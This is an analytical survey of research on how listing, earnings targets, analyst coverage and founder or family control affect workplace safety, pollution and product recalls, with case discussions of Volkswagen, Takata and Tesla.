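In *Production and Externalities*, Chen and Wittry (2026) offer a model to explain what happens when ownership spreads. In it, owners can get managers to work hard either by watching them or by paying a bonus for high output. The bonus is cheap because high output is the best sign that a manager worked hard. But managers can also raise output by skipping safety checks, and owners pay only part of the cost when somebody is hurt.

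The owners could remove that temptation by paying the manager the same for moderate output as for high output. But a lazy manager can also reach moderate output fairly often, so the owners would have to pay more to get the same effort. They accept this expense while watching the manager is cheap, because a manager who is watched needs less incentive from pay. Once the cost of watching rises above a certain amount, they switch to the bonus for high output. A single owner who visits the mine can watch cheaply, whereas small shareholders tend to leave the watching to one another. When fines for accidents are higher, the cost of watching has to rise further before owners switch.

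Chen and Wittry then examined coal mines that passed between private and listed ownership, excluding private equity buyouts. Listed ownership was associated with an 11% rise in output and a 33% rise in safety violations. The increases occurred mainly at companies whose ownership had become most dispersed and at those that used bonuses more. They were smaller at companies with committed institutional shareholders or independent boards, and at mines that had unions or faced strict enforcement. This support for the earlier coal study is only partly independent, because the two papers share an author and a data source.

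Chen and Wittry's best test examines companies that lost major shareholders but stayed listed. In the mid-2010s, California and Norway made two large public investors, the pension fund CalPERS and Norges Bank Investment Management, sell their shares in companies that mined thermal coal, the kind power stations burn. These companies still had to publish accounts, but they had lost shareholders known for watching managers closely. Their output and safety violations then rose, and they raised the profit that managers had to reach to earn a bonus. None of these changes occurred at companies that mined coal for making steel, whose shares the investors did not have to sell.

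Thermal coal was also losing customers to natural gas in those years, which may have put extra pressure on its managers. Still, the result suggests that the trouble comes from nobody watching the managers, and that a listed company with attentive shareholders can avoid some of it.

Disclosure seems to have the opposite effect. Gilje and Wittry cite a 2017 study by Christensen and colleagues, which examined a law requiring SEC-registered mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports. After the law took effect, these owners' mines became safer and less productive.

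### Pollution by listed and private companies

Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, used Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records from 2007 to 2016 to compare greenhouse gas emissions from private and listed companies. These emissions are a clear externality, because almost none of the harm falls on the company that emits them. They found that independent private companies emitted about 33% less than listed companies, after allowing for industry, state, year, size, debt and the amount of plant and equipment. The EPA was also less likely to penalise the private companies.

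Private companies owned by private equity funds emitted about as much as listed companies. They are unlisted and have a single powerful owner, so if listing alone explained the difference in emissions, they should have emitted about as much as other private companies. The funds want to sell the companies at a high price within a few years, which may matter more than whether the shares are publicly traded.

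The result depends heavily on the adjustments. In the raw figures, listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue, partly because private companies were more common in the dirtiest industries. Only about 8% of the companies with emissions data were independent and private, and the most common form among private energy companies was the cooperative, which is owned by its customers. A cooperative may behave differently from a company owned by a founder or a family. Shive and Forster got similar results when they paired each private company with a listed one of similar size in the same industry, but they did not compare the same company before and after it listed.

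They also found that listed companies with larger boards and higher mutual fund ownership emitted less than other listed companies, which fits Chen and Wittry's finding that oversight matters within listed companies.

### Why the results differ

The injury study and the first coal study disagree less than they seem to. When Gilje and Wittry compared the same mine under listed and private ownership, they found no significant difference in ordinary injuries. Deaths did rise under listed ownership, as did the violations least likely to cause an accident. Liang and colleagues measured ordinary injuries, which happen often enough to show up quickly in a company's record, whereas a weak roof support can hold for years before anyone notices. Listed companies may therefore take more care than private ones to prevent frequent accidents, but less to prevent rare disasters.

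The amount of scrutiny also differs between industries. Inspectors visit mines on a fixed schedule whoever owns them, so listing adds little to what the regulator sees. OSHA inspects most workplaces rarely and irregularly, so journalists and non-routine inspections can make more difference there. Liang said in Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours* that the press and regulators can't watch every company equally, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on listed ones.

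Both studies suggest that listed companies respond strongly to being watched. When the mine regulator closed or moved some of its offices, inspectors had further to travel to certain mines. Violations and productivity rose at those with listed owners, but not at those with private ones. The newspaper closures had a similar effect on injuries. Scrutiny probably does less to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, since nobody can trace a flood or drought to one company's power station.

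A selection effect could account for some of the remaining disagreement, because companies choose when to list. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) reports that companies committed fewer safety violations after private equity funds bought them, and that the funds were more likely to later take a company public if its injuries had fallen a lot. Anyone who then compared listed companies with private ones would credit listing with improvements that came before it. In the coal mines, neither violations nor deaths were clearly rising before the change of owner, which is evidence against selection there. But a listed company might have chosen to buy the mines it thought it could work more intensively.

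Economists have a better way to separate the effect of listing from other differences between companies. *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Profitability and Commercialization Strategy* (Larrain, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) compares companies in 16 European countries that listed with companies that tried to list but withdrew. It uses earlier stock market returns to predict which companies would list. A company that withdraws because the market has fallen is much like one that listed a few months earlier, so any later difference between them is more likely to come from listing. The companies that listed became more profitable. The same method could measure the effect of listing on safety.

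### The missing evidence on recalls

All of these studies concern workers or pollution, not faulty products. There appears to be no published study that tracks recalls or injury reports at drug, car or device makers before and after they went public. Most research on recalls covers only listed companies, partly because many of the studies measure how share prices react, and private companies have no share price. Nearly all the large car makers are listed, so researchers have few private ones to compare them with. Drug companies often go public before they have sold anything, so they have no earlier recalls to count.

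*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared listed and private makers of 950 devices that the FDA had cleared. Sixty of the devices had been recalled at least once, with 182 recalls in all. Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for a listed company's device, after adjustment for clinical testing, year of clearance and medical specialty. The margin of error is wide, from 2.4 to 14.6 times.

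The researchers suggest that investors may be pressing listed companies to launch too soon, and call for more research. The recalled devices give this some support. No clinical testing was reported for 40% of those from private companies, compared with 78% for established listed companies and 97% for smaller listed ones. But these figures leave out devices that were never recalled, so they don't show whether listed companies test less in general. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials because the FDA did not require them, but the same lax rule applies to private companies.

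The larger problem is that the comparison does not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device. A fault is more likely to be found in a device with 10,000 users than in one with 100. Listed companies accounted for nearly 99% of the units recalled, and their recalls averaged about 10,500 units, compared with about 1,500 for private companies. Their devices were probably much more widely used, which could explain many of the extra recalls. Listed companies may also admit faults more quickly, which would raise their recall count even if their products were no worse.

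## Quarterly earnings targets and product safety

When a company lists on a stock exchange, so much changes at once that it is hard to know which change affected the safety of its products. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing listed companies with one another. All of them publish accounts and have a daily share price, but only some are struggling to reach an earnings target at any given time. This comparison also makes recalls easier to study, since most research on them already covers listed companies.

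An earnings target is usually the median of the profit-per-share forecasts that analysts at banks and brokers publish before a company reports its results. Missing it even slightly can sharply lower the company's share price. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel give the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent.

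*Short Termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health*, a 2023 working paper by Minjae Kim, cites a 2005 survey of chief financial officers in which 80% said they would cut spending on research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value.

### How researchers identify a company under pressure

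Outsiders can't observe the pressure on managers, so researchers infer it from reported profits. Suppose analysts expect a profit of $1.00 a share. A company on course for $1.30 doesn't need to cut spending to meet that forecast, and one on course for 70 cents can't cut enough to meet it. But a company on course for 98 cents could reach $1.00 or $1.01 with a few small cuts. Companies that meet the forecast or beat it by a cent or two therefore probably include an unusually large number that made such cuts.

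Caskey and Ozel sorted companies by whether they beat the forecast by more than two cents, met it or beat it by up to two cents, just missed it, or missed it by a lot. Other researchers have since adopted their method, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

The method misclassifies many companies. Some report $1.01 because analysts forecast well, and others strain to reach the target but still miss it. If these mistakes are random, they make the gap between pressured companies and the rest look smaller than it is.

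A share buyback can also lift a company over its target, because the profit is divided among fewer shares. Suppose analysts expect $2.00 a share from a company that earns $199 million and has 100 million shares. It would report $1.99 a share, but if it buys back one million shares, it reports $2.01 (ignoring the interest it could have earned on the money). The buyback doesn't make the product worse, but a company that repeatedly does this evidently cares a lot about its targets. Researchers therefore look for companies that would have narrowly missed their targets without a buyback.

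### How reaching a target could make a product worse

Managers can sometimes reach a target by changing an accounting estimate, such as how many customers will fail to pay their bills. This doesn't affect the product. In real earnings management, they change the company's operations instead. For example, a factory might dismiss some of its inspectors. Saving their wages raises this quarter's profit, but the faults they would have caught will lead to warranty claims and recalls in later quarters.

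Overproduction raises reported profit in a less obvious way. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $100 million a quarter and sells one million units. If it makes exactly one million, the whole $100 million counts against the quarter's profit. If it makes 1.25 million, the fixed costs come to $80 per unit. The million units sold then account for $80 million, and the other $20 million is recorded as part of the value of unsold stock. Reported profit is $20 million higher, although the company has sold nothing more. The factory has had to make 25% more units, probably with less time for maintenance and checks.

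Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* that companies suspected of using real earnings management to reach earnings targets were more likely than other companies to recall a product, and issued recalls more often. The link was stronger where managers had more reason to manipulate earnings. It was weaker at companies whose customers had more power over them, perhaps because a car maker that buys most of a supplier's brakes can inspect the brakes and threaten to buy elsewhere. It was also weaker at companies with better growth opportunities, which fits Stein's argument that investors in such companies give less weight to current earnings.

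Greater honesty about faults seems unlikely to explain the higher recall counts here, because managers who are anxious about a target have more reason than usual to hold back bad news. If firm A from the earlier example corrected only 60% of its defects instead of 80%, its defects would have to rise from 10 to at least 14 before its recalls increased. Chen and colleagues also found that lowering quality to reach a target hurt companies' later performance. This points to short-termism, because the companies should not have done worse afterwards if the cuts had harmed only customers.

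### Drug recalls

Kim studied drugs already on sale. Doctors and patients can report side effects to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must pass them on. Kim collected about 8.4 million such reports from January 2012 to September 2017, of which 810,000 involved a death, and matched them by drug and manufacturer to the FDA's recall records. For each company's version of each drug, Kim counted the days between the first report and the start of a recall.

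Kim measured pressure in several ways:

- how often the company met the median forecast or beat it by two cents or less
- how small a share of the company its five largest institutional investors held, since scattered investors find it harder to judge long-term plans
- how often the company bought back shares when it would otherwise have narrowly missed a target

On each measure, the quarter of observations with the highest pressure formed the pressured group.

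Some drugs are riskier than others, so Kim compared companies that sold the same drug. The statistical model estimates the chance that a company will recall a product on a given day if it has not already done so. It adjusts for the number and seriousness of the reports and for the company's size, profits, research spending, investment and debt. The chance of a recall was 48% lower for companies that often just reached their forecasts, 65% lower for those with scattered owners, and 77.5% lower for those that used buybacks to reach targets. Some drugs had been on sale before 2012, so Kim repeated the test without the first 18 months of reports. The chance was then 33%, 56% and 74% lower, respectively.

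The FDA also received between 10% and 48% more reports about pressured companies' versions of a drug than about other companies' versions of the same drug. Kim concludes that these companies delayed recalls and that more patients suffered as a result.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. More than five years after the first report, the estimated total risk of a recall was about 34 in 10,000 for companies that seldom used buybacks to reach targets, and 13 in 10,000 for those that often did. But there were only 381 recalls among roughly 255,000 combinations of a drug and a company, so the estimates mainly compare companies that recalled a drug with companies that never did. Companies with no recalls may just have fewer faulty batches. The finding is also hard to reconcile with that of Chen and colleagues, who found more recalls at pressured companies. Pressure might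 increase faults in one industry and suppress recalls in another, but neither study tests this.

The first report of a side effect is also a poor starting point for measuring delay, because it is often unrelated to the later recall. Kim describes how Bristol-Myers Squibb recalled some of its blood thinner Eliquis in 2017, after one customer complained that a bottle labelled 5 mg contained 2.5 mg tablets. The company responded quickly, but the recall would look years late if the delay were measured from the first report of any side effect.

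Kim suggests that the company was slower to disclose a side effect of the same drug, Eliquis. The company added a newly identified risk to the label in April 2021. By then, the FDA had received 71,563 reports about the drug, including 10,620 deaths. But many people who take blood thinners are already seriously ill, and the FDA warns that a report does not show that the drug caused the harm.

Kim adjusts for company size but not for how much of each drug a company sells, so pressured companies may have more reports only because more patients took their versions.

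Finally, Kim divided the recalls into five groups by speed and compared the companies' share returns. The fastest group took an average of 76 days from the first report, and the slowest took 1,416. Before the recalls, their share returns did not differ significantly. Over the 60 days after a recall, the fastest group's shares did 3.3% better than the market and the slowest group's did 9.8% worse.

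After a year that gap had grown to about 50 percentage points, which is far too large for a late recall to explain. The data begin in 2012, so a recall that took 1,416 days to begin can't have started before late 2015. Kim adjusts for the market as a whole but not for the drug industry, so a bad spell for drug makers late in the period would make slow recalls look worse for shareholders. If slow recalls did cause the gap, delay would harm shareholders as well as patients, and managers who delayed would be short-sighted.

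### Injuries and pollution

Caskey and Ozel's 2017 study of workplace injuries offers better evidence that pressure affects safety. It combines OSHA's injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the accounts of 868 listed companies. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at companies that had met or just beaten their forecasts, compared with 3.69 at other companies. After adjustment for other differences, the injury rate was roughly 12% higher in the main comparison and 5% to 15% higher across the study's estimates.

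Caskey and Ozel also looked for signs of what caused the injuries. At companies that had only just reached their forecasts, injuries rose with output per employee, as one would expect if people were working faster or longer. A 10% rise in output per employee went with about 1% more injuries than at other companies. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers looked instead at changes in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Deeper cuts went with more injuries at companies that had only just reached their forecasts.

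The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker where unions were strong or injuries cost the company more. Among companies that had just reached their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a strong union presence, and 4.8% lower in states where insurance for injured workers cost more. The link was also weaker at companies that relied on government contracts, which they might lose if their safety record was poor. Managers under pressure therefore seem to cut safety most where doing so costs the company least.

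Studies of pollution have found similar patterns. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Liu and colleagues (2021), which found that Chinese state-owned companies under earnings pressure emitted more toxic gas, apparently because they spent less on controlling it. The government that owned these companies had wider aims than profit, but their managers still seem to have accepted more pollution to meet a profit target. In the United States, Thomas and colleagues (2022) found that toxic releases were 15% higher when a company's earnings were close to the forecast than when they were far above or below it.

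The rise in pollution near an earnings target suggests that companies normally spend something on pollution control, perhaps for fear of regulators, and cut that spending when profits fall short. A company that never paid for its emissions would have no reason to control them in any quarter. Impatience may therefore affect pollution even though the harm falls mostly on outsiders.

### More analysts, fewer injuries

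Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer workplace injuries, the opposite of what one might expect if forecasts make companies careless. They used the same OSHA records as Caskey and Ozel, with 31,336 yearly observations from 11,565 workplaces. Analyst coverage at the 75th percentile, compared with the 25th, was associated with 1.27 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers, or 16.4% of the average.

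Analysts don't follow companies at random, so safer companies might attract more of them. To address this, Bradley and colleagues studied companies that lost analysts because a brokerage firm had closed or merged. Such closures and mergers have little to do with safety at the companies the analysts followed. Afterward, injury rates at the affected workplaces were 33.2% higher relative to those at similar workplaces whose companies had not lost analysts. The estimate is surprisingly large, since a company usually loses only one analyst when a brokerage closes, but its direction matches the other results.

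Analysts can have this effect without caring about workers, because accidents cost money and analysts sometimes ask about them. In 2017, for example, a Morgan Stanley analyst praised the electronics maker TE Connectivity for cutting its injury rate from 0.47 to 0.26 per 100 employees in four years. Bradley and colleagues found that managers and analysts talked more about safety on earnings calls when more analysts followed the company. Such companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it. The effect was strongest in industries with weak unions, and analysts who lived near a company had more influence.

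These results don't contradict Caskey and Ozel's. Bradley and colleagues found fewer injuries at companies with more analysts, even after controlling for whether a company had met or just beaten its forecast. Analysts may improve safety by asking questions throughout the year, while managers may cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts when profits are a cent or two per share short. If so, a company with many analysts and no small shortfall to make up would be the safest.

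Head offices also seem to have a mixed influence. A 2020 study cited in *UCLA Anderson Review* found that workplaces easy to reach from headquarters normally had fewer violations, but the pattern reversed when managers were under earnings pressure. An executive who visits a factory can insist on safety or on faster output. Gilje and Wittry found that ownership by a listed company made mines more dangerous only when they were near the owner's headquarters.

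### Does the pressure cause the harm?

A badly run company might struggle to reach its targets and also make poor products, without one causing the other. Poor products could also cause the struggle to reach targets, because defects bring refunds, repairs and lost sales, which reduce profits and may leave the company just short of its forecast.

Caskey and Ozel found the worst injury record among companies that had narrowly met or beaten their forecasts. Bad management alone doesn't explain this well, because injuries should then be highest at companies that missed their forecasts by a lot and lowest at those that beat them comfortably. Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern in pollution. The differences that Chen and colleagues found between managers with strong and weak incentives also suggest that incompetence isn't the only cause.

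Companies that just reach their forecasts may still be unusual in other ways. For example, a company that controls its costs tightly might narrowly reach its forecasts year after year and also have more accidents. Comparing the same company's years with and without earnings pressure would rule out such lasting differences, but not temporary ones. An unexpected rush of orders could lift profits just above the forecast and also cause more accidents by exhausting workers.

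Comparing companies that just reached a target with those that just missed it wouldn't solve the problem either, because managers work hard to reach it. Economists often make this kind of comparison around a cut-off such as a pass mark, where luck decides which side people near it fall on.

Kim's comparison of companies that sell the same drug controls for differences between drugs, but not between the companies. The study classifies each company as pressured or not by its record over the whole period, so it doesn't show what happens when pressure on a company rises. Well-run drug makers could have fewer recalls for reasons unrelated to their earnings targets.

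The brokerage closures deal with the problem best, because companies don't control them. But the closures change how many analysts watch a company, not how close it is to its target. Bradley and colleagues point out that studies of companies that narrowly beat forecasts can't establish cause in the same way. A better test would use an unexpected cost that pushes some companies slightly below their forecasts. A 2018 paper mentioned in *UCLA Anderson Review* comes close to this, finding worse workplace safety at companies that were at risk of missing a forecast and also faced a higher tax bill.

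Earnings pressure therefore probably causes some workplace injuries. The evidence that it makes products more dangerous is weaker, because it comes from comparing companies that may differ in other ways. Chief executives' shareholdings may also matter, since executives who expect to sell shares soon have more to gain from reaching a target.

### Would less frequent reports help?

Governments sometimes change how often all listed companies must report, so researchers can compare companies before and after the change. Several such studies are relevant to a proposal to let American companies report every six months instead of every quarter. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group that opposes the proposal, reviews the evidence in *Semiannual Reporting S7-2026-15* (2026).

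The study most closely related to safety, Ernstberger and colleagues (2017), found that managers made more decisions aimed at reaching earnings targets when European companies had to start publishing quarterly information. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation objects that the study didn't find damage to the companies' long-term value from these decisions. This objection matters less for safety, since a decision can harm customers or workers without harming the company.

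Kraft and colleagues (2018) found that American companies between 1950 and 1970 invested less in fixed assets after they had to report their finances more often. The committee attributes this to investors stopping managers from wasting money. Kraft and colleagues evidently suspected short-term thinking by managers, as they titled their paper *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*. Fu and colleagues (2020) found that companies that reported more often also produced fewer and less valuable patents.

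Other studies found no harm from frequent reporting. Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, and Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2021) found that companies that stopped issuing them did not significantly increase their investment or research spending. However, companies chose whether to stop, so those that did may have differed from the rest. Hillegeist and colleagues (2026) found that more frequent reports helped managers make better investments by making share prices more informative, and that profits were higher for up to five years.

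These studies measured investment, patents and profits, not recalls or injuries, so they offer only indirect evidence about safety. The committee also argues that listed companies could hardly be investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI if quarterly reports made them short-sighted. But investors can see a data centre more easily than they can see thorough testing.

The American proposal followed a recommendation by President Trump in September 2025 (Ho, 2026, *Chair Atkins*). Published on 5 May (SEC, 2026), it would let companies file one half-yearly and one annual report instead of three quarterly reports and an annual one. By August, the agency had received more than 200,000 comment letters (Governance Intelligence, 2026, *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins*). Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) estimates that about 99% of the individually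 written letters opposed the change. SEC chair Paul Atkins replied that many critics had misunderstood the proposal, since companies could still report every quarter.

The SEC's half-yearly reporting rule was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) described a group of professors' criticisms of it. If the SEC adopts the rule, half-yearly reports could begin as soon as 2027, according to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals.

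Even then, quarterly targets might survive. Many companies voluntarily announce quarterly earnings before they file the official report, and the SEC expects these announcements to make up for some of the missing information. As long as companies keep making them, analysts can keep publishing quarterly forecasts, and managers will have the same reason to meet them. The change would also be a poor test of whether quarterly reporting affects recalls. Companies could choose how often to report and revise that choice each year, so any difference in recalls might reflect which companies had switched.

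## Control by founders, families and chief executives with large stakes

A listed company whose founder holds most of the votes still has to publish quarterly accounts, but the other shareholders can't dismiss the founder over a bad quarter. Supporters of founder control argue that such a company can be patient and therefore careful. When some shareholders asked Meta to give up its two classes of shares, the board replied in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) that the structure lets directors and managers "focus on the long term".

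Stein's model supports the claim about patience, because founders who never sell their shares and can't lose a takeover battle have little reason to inflate this year's earnings. But a patient founder may still release products carelessly, either because they accept harm to outsiders or because they badly want to beat a rival. Meta's document lists "Move Fast" before "Focus on Long-Term Impact" among the company's core values.

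Unequal voting rights also don't always protect a chief executive from removal. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at companies with unequal voting rights. It found that these companies' boards differ little from others, apart from having more founders.

### Votes and financial stakes

Founders' share of the votes determines whether investors can overrule them, while their share of the stock determines how much of the company's losses they bear. Henry Ford owned most of his company's stock, so he could outvote the minority shareholders who tried to stop him from building a huge factory in 1917. His descendants have 40% of the votes with about 2% of the stock, according to *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (Shill, 2023). The table gives Shill's figures for four companies, and figures for SpaceX at its listing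 in June 2026. The SpaceX voting figures come from its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the stock figures come from Fortune (2026).

| Company | Who holds the votes | Share of votes | Share of stock | Their part of a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | The Ford family | 40% | About 2% | About $20 million |
| Snap | Two founders | 99% | 9% | $90 million |
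| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 51% | Under 12% | Under $120 million |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 61% | 13% | $130 million |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82% | 42% | $420 million |

A founder with a small stake bears less of the financial cost of pursuing aims other than profit. In the earlier example, waiting costs a company $50 million and early release has an expected cost of $80 million. If beating a rival is worth another $5 million to the founder personally, a founder who owned the whole company would still wait, because waiting would cost $55 million in all. A founder with 13% of the stock would bear $10.4 million of the expected cost of early release. Waiting would cost that founder $6.5 million through the shares plus the $5 million personal value of beating the rival, or $11.5 million, so the founder would release the product early.

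A founder with a small stake also gives up less money by being careful for other people's sake. When most of the harm fell on the public, early release was expected to cost the company only $20 million, so waiting meant giving up $30 million. A sole owner would wait only if the public's safety was worth at least $30 million to them, while a founder with 13% of the stock would wait if it was worth $3.9 million. Separating votes from stock therefore gives more weight to the founder's own motives, whether good or bad. Shill warns that founders can use a company's resources "for personal as well as business ends", though he is more concerned with political influence than with product safety.

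### Chief executives who own more stock recall devices later

The best evidence on large stakes comes from medical devices. Darby, Ketchen and colleagues (2023), in *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, examined 2,144 recalls by 50 listed companies between 2002 and 2015. They found that companies whose chief executives owned more stock took longer to start a recall, especially when the defect was severe.

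A 2% increase in the chief executive's share of the company was associated with a 26-day delay in device recalls, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where one of the researchers works. In *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review interprets this as an increase of two percentage points, such as from 1% to 3%. That is the only plausible reading, since a rise from 1% to 1.02% could hardly delay a recall by almost a month.

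A three-week delay also nearly doubled the average fall in the share price when the recall came, though the effect was not significant for minor defects. Chief executives with large holdings therefore seem to have acted against their own interests.

They may have hoped that no recall would be necessary. Suppose a prompt recall would cut the share price by 1%, and a recall three weeks later would cut it by 2%. Waiting makes financial sense only if the company has a better than even chance of never having to recall the device. That is true whether the chief executive owns $1 million of stock or $100 million. But a prompt recall costs the first chief executive $10,000 and the second $1 million, so the second has a stronger financial motive to weigh against any concern for patients.

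The larger fall after a late recall might have another cause. Some faults are harder to trace and have injured more people by the time the company acts, and investors would react badly to those anyway. Darby and colleagues got consistent results when they compared similar companies and tested whether cause and effect might run the other way. But their measure of delay, like others, leaves out faults that never led to a recall.

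The study is also better evidence about financial stakes than about control. A chief executive with 3% of an ordinary listed company could lose a lot of money from a recall, and the board can still dismiss them. A controlling founder also risks a large financial loss, but not dismissal. The founder might therefore recall a product sooner, because they don't fear being dismissed, or later, because nobody can force them to act.

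Some chief executives may delay recalls to avoid blame. *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry* (Mayo, Ball and Mills, 2022) examined 584 voluntary recalls at 125 listed companies that appointed 307 new chief executives between 1992 and 2016, and found a distinctive pattern in recalls after a new chief executive arrived. Ball told Carrier Management (2022) that loose regulation of consumer products lets companies and their chief executives time recalls to avoid blame.

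Unlike a new chief executive, a founder usually can't blame a predecessor for a faulty product. *Carrier Management* gives the example of John Foley, the co-founder who ran the exercise company Peloton. In April 2021, the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned families with small children to stop using one of Peloton's treadmills after a child died. Peloton called the warning misleading, but recalled the machines less than three weeks later, and Foley apologised for the company's first response.

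### Stock options and family ownership

Boards often pay chief executives in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The holder gains when the share price rises but doesn't lose in the same way when it falls. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy shares at today's price of $100, and a rushed launch is equally likely to raise the price to $130 or cut it to $70. On average, a shareholder gains nothing from the launch. The chief executive gains $30 a share if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, which is an average gain of $15 a share.

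Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, tested whether stock options make chief executives less careful about product safety. They followed 386 chief executives of listed, FDA-regulated companies from 2004 to 2011. When options made up a larger share of a chief executive's pay over two years, the company was more likely to have recalls in the following year. The link was strongest for chief executives new to the job.

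Stock options made little difference to the number of recalls at companies run by their founders. The researchers suggest that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout, according to a University of Notre Dame article (Gilroy, 2015). But founders often own so much stock already that a few more options would barely change their incentives, which could also explain the result. The result also covers only how founders respond to options, so their companies could still have as many recalls as any others.

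The study of options found more recalls under chief executives who held many options, which suggests that their companies took less care before releasing products. The study of shareholdings looked at correction after release, and found that chief executives with large shareholdings were slower to recall products. Adam Wowak suggested paying chief executives in shares that they must keep for several years, so that they also lose money when a gamble fails. That might improve testing, but the later findings on medical devices suggest that it could also slow recalls.

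Other research is more favourable to owners who manage their own companies. *Product-Harm Management, Before the Harm*, from Smith School of Business, describes a study in which Saim Kashmiri and Jacob Brower followed 116 large American companies for six years. Companies with more family or managerial ownership had fewer product-harm crises, such as recalls of toxic infant formula. Founding families made more difference when a family member was chairman or chief executive.

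Owners who were slow to admit faults would also have fewer public crises, so counting crises has the same weakness as counting recalls. But Kashmiri and Brower also found that these companies put more emphasis on product quality, which they measured partly through certification and outside audits. This suggests that at least some of the difference in crises was real.

Investors seem to trust family companies too. *Family firms and product recalls* (Martins and Pires, 2024) examined 2,576 recalls in the American car industry between 2010 and 2021, and found that share prices fell less when a family company announced one. Martins and Pires attribute this partly to families' longer horizons and greater emphasis on quality. However, the benefit did not rise steadily with the family's stake. A smaller fall in the share price also shows only that investors expected the recall to cost the company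 less.

### Volkswagen, Takata and Tesla

Some of the car industry's worst recent failures happened at companies with patient, powerful owners. In 2015 the Porsche and Piëch families held just over half of the votes at Volkswagen through a holding company, and the German state of Lower Saxony held another 20%, so no outside investor could have threatened the managers over poor quarterly results.

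Volkswagen nevertheless sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Outside researchers measured the excess in 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems. That December it began an American recall, which did not fix the cars but would count in the company's favour if care were measured by the number of recalls. Volkswagen admitted the fraud only in September 2015.

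Most of the harm fell on people who breathed the exhaust, so a longer horizon gave the owners little reason to prevent it. The managers also had a long-term goal, set in the late 2000s, of making Volkswagen the world's largest car maker by 2018, and diesels that looked clean were part of the plan for America. The case shows that patient owners with large stakes can fail to prevent a fraud, even one that eventually cost the company more than €30 billion. Prosecutors charged managers and engineers, not the families or the state, so it isn't evidence that the owners wanted the fraud.

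Takata, a Japanese airbag maker, carried the name of its founding family, the Takadas, who held a majority of the shares. The founder's grandson ran the company. Its airbags used ammonium nitrate, a propellant that could deteriorate after years of heat and humidity and then explode with enough force to spray metal at the driver. More than 25 people died in the United States alone, and car makers there had to recall about 67 million airbags.

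In 2017, Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving car makers false test data. American prosecutors said the deception began in about 2000. Takata didn't list its shares in Tokyo until 2006, so pressure from public investors can't have started it. Large customers didn't stop it either, although Chen and colleagues found that powerful customers weakened the link between earnings pressure and recalls. Takata filed for bankruptcy a few months after the plea, without enough money to pay for all the harm. A family may have more to gain from hiding a fault than from correcting it if the truth would probably ruin its company.

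Musk has dominated Tesla without a majority of its votes. Each Tesla share carries one vote, and in late 2023 he owned about 13% of the shares, not counting options. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) but agreed to update the software. NHTSA closed its 2021 investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused the system. It then opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate.

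Tesla could send the software repair to most cars within days, but more than two years had passed since the investigation began. Easy updates don't help much if the company disputes that anything is wrong. The delay fits the findings on chief executives with large shareholdings, but it could also reflect a genuine disagreement about whether the driver or the car was at fault. Tesla also had far more cars using such a system than most rivals, so investigators had more crashes to find.

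These three companies can show that patient or powerful owners don't guarantee safety, but not that such owners make companies more dangerous. They are famous because something went wrong, and family companies that fix defects in time get less attention. Companies without such owners have had similar failures. General Motors had no controlling founder or family, yet it took about a decade to recall cars whose ignition switches could cut the engine and disable the airbags. A compensation fund linked that fault to 124 deaths. Ford, on the other hand, already had its special family shares when it sold the Pinto. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many companies of each kind made similar products without a disaster.

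### The people in charge

Companies with the same form of ownership may also differ because different people run them. *The Politics of Product Safety* (2025) examined 4,072 serious recalls of medical products by 88 companies between 2002 and 2015. The researchers used top executives' political donations to estimate how liberal or conservative each company's leadership was. They expected liberal executives to give more weight to customers' safety, and conservative ones to financial returns.

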